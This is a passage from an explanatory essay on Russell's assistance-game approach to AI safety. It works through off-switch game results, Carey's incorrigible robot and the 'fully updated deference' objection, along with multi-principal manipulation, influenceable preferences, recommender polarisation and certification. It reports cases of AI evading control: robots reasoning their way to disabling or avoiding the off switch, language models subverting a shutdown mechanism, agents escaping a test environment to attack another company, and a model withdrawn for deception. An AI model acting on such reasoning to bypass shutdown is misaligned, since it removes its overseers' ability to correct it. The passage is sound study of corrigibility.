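where $e$ is now the usual mathematical constant and a larger $\beta$ means a more erratic human. With $\beta = 5$, she blocks the +10 action 12 percent of the time but allows the −20 action only 2 percent of the time. In the first example, waiting for her is worth about 6.1.

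If the robot's belief about $U$ is a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the incentive has a general formula, the paper's Theorem 2:

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\, \mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)] - |\mu| \Pr(C)$$

$\pi'$ is the slope of $\pi$, so the first term measures how strongly the human's choice responds to the action's value, scaled by the robot's uncertainty. $C$ is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The second term is the value that would be lost if she overruled it at random. The robot waits when the first term is larger. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) drops the assumption of a normal distribution and shows that for any belief and any pattern of human error, the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

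The formula also shows how small the incentive can get. With a perfectly rational human, a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 3, $\Delta$ is about 0.76. If the standard deviation falls to 1, it is about 0.08, and if the mean then rises to 3, it is about 0.0004. Any real disadvantage to waiting would outweigh an incentive that small.

In a simulation by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, robots were most useful when their uncertainty matched the evidence. A simulated designer built the robots for unknown customers, each of whom gave a rough indication of what she wanted. Robots that were too unsure trusted these indications less than they should have. They were more willing to wait but less useful, because they were worse at picking an action to propose. Their usefulness fell more steeply when they had more actions to choose from.

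### A robot that can learn without waiting

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge in their conclusion that the robot in their game can learn about $U$ only from the human's decision about the switch. A robot with other sources of information might disable the switch, learn what it needs to know and then decide for itself.

In the first example, suppose the robot can do this by watching the human until it knows $U$. It then acts only if the action is good, which is worth 7. Deferring is worth $7 - 13e$, so if watching loses no points, the robot prefers to bypass any human who ever makes a mistake. If she errs 10 percent of the time, deferring is worth 5.7, and the robot would give up as much as 1.3 points to learn $U$ for itself.

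The entry *Problem of fully updated deference* in the online encyclopedia Arbital turns this into a general objection. It argues that a machine that lets people shut it down because they know something about its true goal that it does not would do even better to learn the goal by observing them and then pursue it itself. Once it has learned all it can, it has no further reason to defer to them. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) presents the objection as a response from Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), to Russell's research centre at Berkeley.

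Russell's side can reply with a 2017 proof by Smitha Milli, working with Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and Russell. It shows that a robot with correct beliefs about a human's preferences does at least as well, on average, when it departs from her instructions as when it follows them. If the robot has learned what she wants, switching it off helps nobody, and the car is right to keep driving when the toddler tries to switch it off. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes the two sides as disagreeing over whether this disobedience is a feature or a bug.

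The reply depends on the word "correct". *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a game in which a robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability. Only the human knows which. In 10 percent of games, the programmers have made a sign error, and the robot assigns the risky action a value of either 2 or 54. The faulty robot is still uncertain, but both values are greater than 1, so it takes the risky action whatever the human does. In 5 percent of games this causes a loss of 50, which is enough to make the game a loss on average.

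Adding an off switch does not help, because the faulty robot assigns a value of 0 to shutting down and at least 2 to going ahead. If the programmers hard-code obedience to a shutdown order, the human can request the safe action and shut down any robot that doesn't take it, for an average value of 0.9. But the faulty robot will avoid the point where she would give the order if it can.

Astral Codex Ten gives the example of an AI that aims to cover the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour and is unsure only which colour that is. It has a reason to ask people about the colour, but no reason to let them stop it.

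Milli's group had proposed a check for such errors, in which the robot follows orders for a while and then tests whether its model of the human predicts them. Carey answers that a check for some kinds of error leaves the robot unresponsive to the others. His argument is stronger, since an off switch is meant for when everything else has failed, including the robot's model of what people want. But his numbers are invented, so they don't show how often real designs would fail this way.

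### Doubts about the prior and the decision theory

In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) reaches a similar conclusion without assuming a programming error. Rob, an AI assistant, is considering booking a hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anywhere between −10 and 90, so booking without asking is worth 40 on average. If Alice always answers truthfully, asking is worth 40.5, because she approves 90 percent of the time and the booking is then worth 45 on average. But Rob might mishear Alice, or she might lie or deceive herself. If her answer is misleading with probability $\epsilon$, asking is worth $40.5 - 41\epsilon$, and Rob books without asking once $\epsilon$ passes about 1.2 percent.

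This is the $L/(G+L)$ rule again, with $G = 40.5$ and $L = 0.5$. Neth adds the question of where Rob's confidence comes from. The off-switch game was supposed to spare designers from writing down a correct reward function, but if people sometimes send misleading signals, designers have to write down a reasonable prior instead, which may be just as hard. Neth applies this to Russell's example of a plan to stop climate change that permanently turns the sky orange. A robot with an odd prior might be confident enough to go ahead without asking.

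Rob would still be willing to listen to Alice if it could then choose its own action. With $\epsilon$ at 2 percent, it would book the hotel whatever she said.

Neth also doubts that every AI would value learning. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that free information never lowers expected utility, but his proof assumes an agent that maximises expected utility and is certain that it will update by Bayes' rule. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst case may refuse free evidence because it could be misleading. Exact Bayesian updating is also too hard to compute in general, so a real machine would have to approximate it and should allow for the chance of error. Neth shows that any such chance makes it rational to refuse information in some situation. A machine is therefore not guaranteed to accept free information every time, but the situations where it would refuse may be rare,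 and misleading answers seem the more practical worry.

### When each side knows something the other does not

In the original game the human knows everything the robot knows. Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt's *Human Control* (2023) lists four conditions under which an assistance-game robot will shut down whenever a vigilant human would ask it to. One is that the robot knows what the human has observed. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), by Garber, Subramani and colleagues including Russell, studies what happens when each side has private information.

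In their main example, an assistant has some code that would delete files for a user. The user knows which version of the operating system she has, and the assistant knows which version the code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code pays:

| User's system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, the user can't tell which code it has. The code is worth −1 on average on version 1.0, so she blocks it, and 2 on average on version 2.0, so she allows it, for an overall average of 1. The pair does better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern. The user then knows that any request is for modern code, so she can block it on version 1.0 and allow it on version 2.0, which raises the average to 1.75. So even when the human is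 perfectly rational, the best policy for both of them can be for the assistant to sometimes act without asking.

Giving the human more information can make the assistant defer less. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the assistant always waited for the user when she knew only the first digit of her version number. When she knew the whole number, it ran one kind of code without asking, and the average payoff rose from 1 to 4/3.

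If the assistant can tell the human everything it has seen, always deferring is again among the best policies. But a channel that carries only part of that information can make the assistant defer less. Garber and colleagues also show that an assistant that knows everything the human knows never needs to wait for her, which is close to the fully updated deference objection.

An optimal assistant in these games acts to maximize the payoff, so its failure to wait is harmful only if the payoff leaves out something people care about. Garber and colleagues say the payoff may do so, which would bring back the problem the new model was meant to solve.

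### People who cannot rank their options

Russell's model assumes that people can rank any two futures. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) have the human state some preferences first, and the robot learns her utility function from them. They confirm that a robot facing an imperfectly rational human will stay under her control only if it models its own uncertainty.

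Their later paper, *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), considers someone who finds two options incomparable, perhaps because one is cheaper and the other fairer. If researchers force her to choose, as they do when collecting comparisons for RLHF, she may pick one today and the other tomorrow. The robot will treat the reversals as mistakes, which gives it less reason to defer to people. Benavoli and colleagues therefore want people to be able to answer that they cannot choose.

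They also propose giving shutdown orders absolute priority. If the robot merely loses 1,000 points for evading an order, a task worth 1,001 justifies evading it. Under their scheme, the robot compares its options first by whether they obey the order and considers the task only to break ties, so no task is valuable enough to justify evasion. This is closer to Carey's hard-coded switch than to Russell's hope that deference would follow from uncertainty alone, and like the switch, it depends on the designers getting that one part right. In experiments that Benavoli and colleagues cite, several leading language models sometimes subverted a shutdown mechanism to finish a task.

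### Correcting a robot that has the wrong idea

A robot can leave its off switch alone and still be impossible to redirect. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac give the example of a block-building robot that uses plain inverse reinforcement learning. If it starts with a probability of more than two-thirds on the wrong shape, it finishes that shape no matter what the human does or how rational she is.

Their alternative robot, which treats a block at the side as a message, works out the meaning by reasoning about why she put it there. Suppose each correct block earns a point and each wrong one loses a point, and the robot starts with a belief of 0.2 in the shape that needs the side block. It imagines a human who is dealing with a plain, slightly erratic robot, and works out what each move would be worth to her, counting the reply:

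| She wants | Block at the side | Block on top |
|---|---|---|
| The shape that needs the side block | 0.68 | −0.24 |
| The shape that allows either | 1.32 | 1.76 |

If she wanted the second shape, she would do better to build upwards, because the robot might misread a side block. A side block is therefore a sign that she wants the first shape. If the robot assumes she reliably picks the better move, seeing a side block makes it certain that she wants the first shape, no matter how strongly it believed otherwise.

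The method works exactly in games where every goal has its own signal and the human loses nothing by sending it. Someone who wanted the second shape but casually put a block at the side would get the wrong shape. The robot must also have the right goal on its list, so this reasoning would not fix Carey's faulty robot.

### Leaving the world as people arranged it

Russell's third result is that a robot will generally be "minimally invasive", meaning it avoids changing things whose value it doesn't know. Uncertainty alone does not imply this. If a robot thinks a vase is as likely to be a nuisance as a treasure, the two possibilities cancel out and the robot has no reason to walk around the vase.

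The missing evidence comes from a 2019 paper that Russell cites by Rohin Shah, Dmitrii Krasheninnikov and colleagues. They observe that people have usually been acting in a place long before a robot arrives, so its present state already reflects what they want. The robot considers each possible set of preferences $\theta$ and asks how likely people with those preferences would have been to leave the world in its present state $s$:

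$$P(\theta \mid s) \propto P(\theta) \sum_{\text{histories ending in } s} P(\text{history} \mid \theta)$$

Suppose the vase stands on a direct route across a room and is still intact after the owner has crossed the room ten times. If she didn't care about the vase and had an even chance of knocking it over on each crossing, it would have survived all ten with a probability of about 0.001. If she did care, she would have walked around it. A robot that initially put the chance that she cared at 1 percent should now put it at about 91 percent. Dust on top of a wardrobe is much weaker evidence of what she wants, because it would have gathered there whether or not she wanted it there.

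In small simulated environments, the method inferred side effects to avoid and ways people wanted things arranged. It relies on the robot having an accurate model of how the world works and what people could have changed. For example, hardly anyone wants air pollution, but a robot that overestimated people's power to remove it might infer from its persistence that they like it.

Russell adds that even a robot that knows nothing about human preferences will take "empowering" actions, which give people more options. He cites nothing for this, but a simple argument supports it. If a person's options have independent values spread evenly between 0 and 1, and she picks the best of $n$, she gets $n/(n+1)$ on average. Giving her a second option raises that average from 0.5 to 0.67, and the robot needn't know what either option is worth to her.

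Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call their own robot "maximally empowering", but they make a different claim, that it lets the human convey and achieve any goal on its list. The argument from options is another form of the off-switch proof, since both rest on the value of letting a well-informed person choose, and it needs the same condition. The robot has to know at least that the person will choose well, and that the new option has no drawbacks and removes no others. Unlocking the medicine cabinet would give a toddler more options, but the toddler can't be relied on to choose well.

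## Several people, changing preferences and enforcement

The proofs about assistance games and off switches mostly concern one person with fixed preferences. But a machine's actions usually affect many people, and their preferences change, sometimes because of the machine. Russell raises both problems and asks who would make companies build the kind of machine he proposes, but he leaves all three questions open.

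### Adding up preferences

Suppose Ana and Ben share a robot that has time for one job this evening. Each person's favourite job scores 1 and their least favourite scores 0.

| Job | Ana | Ben | Sum | Sum if Ana's scores triple | Sum if Ben's scores triple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cook dinner | 1 | 0 | 1 | **3** | 1 |
| Mow the lawn | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | **3** |
| Tidy the house | 0.4 | 0.7 | **1.1** | 1.9 | 2.5 |

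Any of the three jobs can be the best choice, depending on how Ana's scale compares with Ben's, and their choices don't reveal that. Ana's 0.4 means that she is indifferent between a tidy house for certain and a 40 percent chance of dinner, which stays true if all her scores triple. A robot could therefore learn everything about each person's choices and still not know which job to do. If it never gets other evidence about the scales, Russell's argument about unresolvable uncertainty applies. The robot acts on an average taken from its prior, so its designers have in effect decided how much weight each person gets.

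There is a mathematical argument for adding people's utilities. John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that if a group's preferences obey the same axioms as an individual's, and the group is indifferent whenever all its members are, then the group must be maximising a weighted sum of their utilities. But the theorem doesn't determine the weights. Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), which Russell cites, imagines a "utility monster" who gains so much more utility from resources than other people do that maximising a simple sum would mean giving it everything.

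Amartya Sen replies in *The Possibility of Social Choice* (1999) that rough comparisons are often enough. We can be confident that Nero gained less from the burning of Rome than the other Romans lost, without matching everyone's utilities exactly. In the example, tidying is the best job as long as one unit on Ana's scale is worth between 0.75 and 1.17 units on Ben's. That range is fairly narrow, but many real decisions, like the Nero case, don't need such a precise comparison.

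Some preferences are about other people. Let $a$ be how well Ana's own life goes and $b$ how well Ben's does, and suppose Ben also dislikes Ana's doing well, with strength $k$. The sum becomes

$$a + (b - ka) = b + (1-k)a.$$

If $k$ is 0.5, the robot counts Ana's welfare at half weight. If $k$ is above 1, the robot does best by harming her. Mild malice also adds up. If a hundred people each dislike Ana with a strength of 0.02, her weight falls to −1. In the 1977 paper that Russell cites, Harsanyi excludes sadism, envy, resentment and malice from the sum. This seems morally right to me, but designers would have to write in this rule, since nobody can learn from people's behaviour which of their preferences ought to count.

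Harsanyi's rule also excludes preferences that aren't cruel. Thorstein Veblen described in 1899 how people buy things to display their wealth, and Fred Hirsch later used the term "positional goods" for things whose value depends on other people having less of them. Someone who wants the biggest house in the street has preferences of the same form as Ben's, with a negative weight on the neighbours' success. If designers drop all such preferences, they ignore much of what people work for. If they keep them, robots that each serve one household will keep building extensions without any household getting ahead.

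Russell thinks critics make too much of such disagreements. In Noema's *Human-Compatible AI*, he replies to an essay on plural values that the problem is "far from impossible to handle", and gives the example of a simple utilitarian AI that adds up everyone's utilities. He also points out that machines could resolve most moral dilemmas wrongly without causing a catastrophe, because human survival is not a dilemma. That is a good reason to treat control as the more urgent problem, but it doesn't determine what the robot should do for Ana and Ben.

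### The incentive to mislead the robot

A person has no reason to deceive a robot that serves only her, because it shares her payoff, but when a robot serves two people, each may want to influence it in their own favor. Allan Gibbard proved in 1973 that any non-random procedure for choosing among three or more outcomes either lets one person dictate the result or sometimes gives people an incentive to misrepresent what they want.

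Arnaud Fickinger, Simon Zhuang and colleagues, including Russell, tried to solve this problem in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (2020). In their game, people first work for themselves while the robot watches, and then the robot acts to maximise the sum of the people's payoffs. They prove that if people earn a large enough share of the total reward through their own work, honesty is each person's best strategy whatever the others do.

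The reason is that people who pretend have to make choices that leave them worse off. Suppose there is soup in the kitchen, and having curry delivered takes away 3 points. Ben prefers curry to soup by 1 point, and the robot knows that Ana prefers soup by 3. If Ben is honest, he eats the soup. If he orders curry instead, he ends up 2 points worse off at each meal, but a robot that assumes his choices show his true preferences will conclude that he loves curry and may serve it to both of them from then on. If Ben pretends for three meals and the robot then serves curry for ten, he loses 6 points and gains 10, while Ana loses 30. With $m$ meals of his own and $n$ from the robot, Ben no longer benefits from pretending when $2m \ge n$, so he stays honest if people provide at least a third of the meals themselves.

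This protection weakens as the robot does more, so it suits an apprentice better than the highly capable machines Russell worries about, which would do nearly all the work.

### Which self to help

A single person can pose a similar problem because their preferences change over time. In *If We Succeed*, Russell asks whether a machine in 2022 should serve the person of 2022, the person of 2035 or some average of the two. He doesn't think preventing change can be the answer, because newborns lack the rich preferences of adults and have to acquire them from somewhere.

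Richard Pettigrew's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2020), which Russell cites, treats a person's past, present and future selves rather like members of a group and defends using a weighted average of their utilities. Suppose a woman is choosing between a job in the city, which she now rates at 8, and one in the country, which she rates at 5. She expects that after some years she would rate city life at 6 and country life at 9, whichever job she had taken. If her present self has weight $w$ and her future self $1 - w$, the city scores $6 + 2w$ and the country $9 - 4w$, so she should choose the city only if $w$ is above one half. Somebody has to choose that weight, and the two selves' ratings have to be on a common scale, just as Ana's and Ben's do.

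Things get worse when a machine can influence which future self appears. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), by Micah Carroll, Davis Foote and colleagues including Russell, studies this case. Let $\theta_t$ be the person's preferences at time $t$, which the machine's earlier actions may have changed. Two obvious objectives are

$$\sum_t R_{\theta_0}(s_t, a_t) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_t R_{\theta_t}(s_t, a_t).$$

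The first judges everything by the preferences the person started with, so a machine tutoring a child who hates reading would have no reason to help the child come to love it. The second judges each moment by the preferences of that moment, so the machine can raise its score by making people easier to please. Carroll and colleagues compare eight such definitions of alignment. Each either tolerates influence that people wouldn't want or is so cautious that the machine is of little use. (The 2026 learning result for repeated assistance games avoids the difficulty by fixing the sequence of preferences in advance.)

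### Do click-maximising algorithms change people?

Russell's example is social media. He writes that algorithms rewarded for clicks will learn to manipulate people "to make them more predictable in their clicking behavior", and that this "may be contributing" to polarisation and extremism in many countries. His source for the mechanism is a 2019 Wired opinion piece he wrote with Olaf Groth and Mark Nitzberg.

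Made-up numbers can illustrate the logic. Suppose a user with mixed tastes clicks on 30 percent of varied posts but only 20 percent of partisan ones. After seeing 20 partisan posts, she acquires a taste for them and clicks on half of those that follow. Over 100 posts, varied recommendations get 30 clicks, while partisan ones get 44, with 4 from the first 20 posts and 40 from the other 80. An algorithm that maximises only the chance of the next click would never start showing her partisan posts, because 20 percent is less than 30. One that maximises total clicks would do so for any such user expected to see more than 30 posts. The argument therefore applies to systems that optimise over long periods, but many recommenders have only predicted the next click or view.

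Learning algorithms have found this strategy in simulations. In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021), Charles Evans and Atoosa Kasirzadeh trained one on simulated users, and it consistently learned to polarise them early so that its later recommendations would succeed more often. But the researchers had built these users to be susceptible to polarisation, and how closely real people resemble them remains an open question.

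The largest field experiments found little sign of polarisation. In a study of 23,391 Facebook users and 21,373 Instagram users, Andrew Guess and colleagues (2023) moved some consenting users from the usual ranked feed to a chronological one for three months around the 2020 US election. Those users spent less time on the platforms, but their political attitudes did not detectably change. In a study of 23,377 Facebook users, Brendan Nyhan and colleagues (2023) cut content from like-minded sources by about a third for one group and found no measurable effect on eight attitudes, including hostility to the other party. Critics later pointed out that Facebook had made emergency changes to its ranking during the election period, so the ordinary feed in Guess's comparison may have been unusually mild.

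Later experiments on X did find effects. For ten days during the 2024 US campaign, Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues (2025) used a browser extension to reorder the feeds of 1,256 volunteers, moving posts that expressed partisan hostility or anti-democratic attitudes up or down. Feelings towards the opposing party shifted by about 2 points on a 100-point scale, becoming warmer when people saw fewer of these posts and colder when they saw more.

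Germain Gauthier and colleagues (2026), in *The Political Effects of X's Feed Algorithm*, assigned nearly 5,000 American users to a ranked or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Switching the algorithm on moved people's opinions on several current issues in a conservative direction, but switching it off did not move them back. One reason is that the algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after it was switched off. Neither switch had a significant effect on hostility between parties. The asymmetry matters for the Facebook results because an experiment that switches an algorithm off can miss changes it has already caused.

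Russell's cautious "may be contributing" therefore holds up as a statement about what feeds do, at least in the United States, where all four experiments took place. None of the experiments tested whether an algorithm had learned to make people more predictable, and the observed effects could come from ranking posts by engagement, without any long-term strategy. His unqualified claim that algorithms will learn to manipulate people goes further than this evidence.

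### Whether preferences are the right target

Tan Zhi-Xuan, Micah Carroll and colleagues argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) that Russell and many others are wrong to make preferences the target of alignment. A ranking of outcomes leaves out the reasons behind it. Two people may make the same choices, one to keep a promise and the other for fear of being caught breaking it, but they would want different advice. People also construct many preferences on the spot, and sometimes can't compare their options at all. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would instead have AI systems follow standards suited to their social role, such as those of a good assistant, which the people affected would negotiate and agree on.

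Ana and Ben might agree, for instance, that the robot will cook one evening and mow the next. This gives each of them 0.5 on average, a lower total than tidying, but they can agree to it without comparing their scales.

Russell has a partial answer, because he defines preferences to cover everything a person cares about, including fairness and promises. The standards people agree on are then further evidence about their preferences. This broad definition makes it hard to object to preferences as the machine's goal, but it also makes them much harder to infer from behaviour. The alternative, a negotiated written standard for a good assistant, is another stated objective, so a capable machine might satisfy its wording while defeating its purpose. The negotiation would also have to represent people who can't take part, such as future generations.

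### Standards and certification

Russell hopes that researchers will agree on design templates for provably beneficial AI, which would give regulators something concrete to require. He expects economic incentives to favour strict standards early on, because one company's failure would damage the whole industry. In *If We Succeed*, he cites phone apps as a small precedent, since they have to meet software standards that are checked automatically.

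A company has less incentive to prevent damage when its rivals share the harm. Suppose there are five equal companies, and each release of an untested system does an expected 40 points of damage to the industry, or 8 to each company. If one company waits for testing, it avoids 8 points of damage but loses 10 points of business to its rivals. Every company therefore releases, and each suffers an expected 40 points of damage. A rule that made all five wait would leave them all better off, so they have good reason to want a standard even though each has little reason to adopt one alone.

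Russell now describes the industry in much the same way. In *AI Has Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition*, Gardels quotes him as saying that a chief executive who held back a system until the control problem was solved would lose the company and be fired. According to Russell, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind want to stop, but only if everyone else does. He told NDTV that the head of another company had privately called a Chernobyl-scale disaster the best case, because it would get governments to regulate.

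Russell was right that the industry would come to favour common rules, but it did so later than he had expected, after serious failures. Millar (2026), in *We Have Failed Our First Collective AI Safety Challenge*, recounts how OpenAI admitted in July 2026 that its agents had broken out of a test environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI development to slow down, and Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman endorsed the call. Clark reports that 1,337 employees of leading laboratories also asked the US government to support an international effort to pace AI development.

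OpenAI scrapped the model it had planned to release as GPT-6.1 Astra after tests showed that it was deceptive. "I think it's about time," Russell said in an October 2026 interview with The Information, *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*. The Ukrainian news site InternetUA summarised the interview in *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026). By its account, Russell regrets the term "value alignment", which he first used in 2014, because it leads people to think that the only solution is a machine that knows exactly what they want. He thinks such a machine is unattainable and that it is a mistake to treat alignment as something developers do once before leaving the machine to run.

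This is less of a retreat than the headline suggests, because the chapter already assumes that nobody can state human preferences completely, and its machine is meant to be safe because it keeps learning. Russell now puts more emphasis on law. InternetUA's *Не сповільнювати, а сертифікувати* (2026), reporting on an article in The Guardian, describes his objection to Amodei's plan to slow down. He wants AI to be treated like aircraft, which may not fly until they have passed their tests and the government has certified them, however long that takes. He puts the acceptable risk of losing control at about one in 100 million per year, compared with the one in ten or one in five that he attributes to some company leaders.

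Testing alone could never establish such a figure. If a system has a yearly failure probability $p$, the chance of no failure in $n$ independent system-years is $(1-p)^n$, which drops to 5 percent only when $n$ is about $3/p$. For one in 100 million, that is about 300 million system-years without a failure. A certificate would have to rely mainly on an argument from the system's design, so Russell's legal proposal still needs the templates he hoped for in 2022.

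Russell has also proposed a narrower approach, "behavioral red lines", which are limits that a system must never cross. He told the German newspaper Handelsblatt (2026) that they are needed because general-purpose AI has too many uses for anyone to write down every possible harm. A ban on breaking into other computers would be an obvious candidate. Red lines are fixed rules, which he distrusts as objectives, but they only have to name some unacceptable acts, and a regulator can check for those without knowing what everyone wants.

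### The malware problem

Certification works on companies that submit to it, but Russell still worries about people who won't, and he points to the world's poor record against malware. In *If We Succeed*, he imagines a "Dr. Evil" who removes the safety catch from an AI system to take over the world, but destroys it instead. Phone standards work because Apple and Google largely control what people can install, but nobody has that power over software in general. Russell notes that the societies in Samuel Butler's *Erewhon* and Frank Herbert's *Dune* solved the problem by banning intelligent machines, and he hopes for something less drastic.

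By November 2026, Russell was proposing hardware controls. Daily Baltic's *Russell warns open-weight AI could put weapons in billions of hands* (2026) summarises his interview with the Estonian broadcaster ERR about open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Users can strip out the models' safeguards, and nobody can recall them once they are released, so Russell suggests manufacturing chips with a security lock that users can't remove. He also wants a universal way to shut down AI agents, using a cryptographic code that a dangerous model could not decipher, disable or escape by copying itself.

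Russell still recommended machines that remain uncertain about their goals, and said that when they lack information they should put humanity's interests before a single user's. But the shutdown code is meant for machines that would not defer to anyone, and it has to work whatever they believe about human preferences. A lock in new chips would also not affect the chips people already own.
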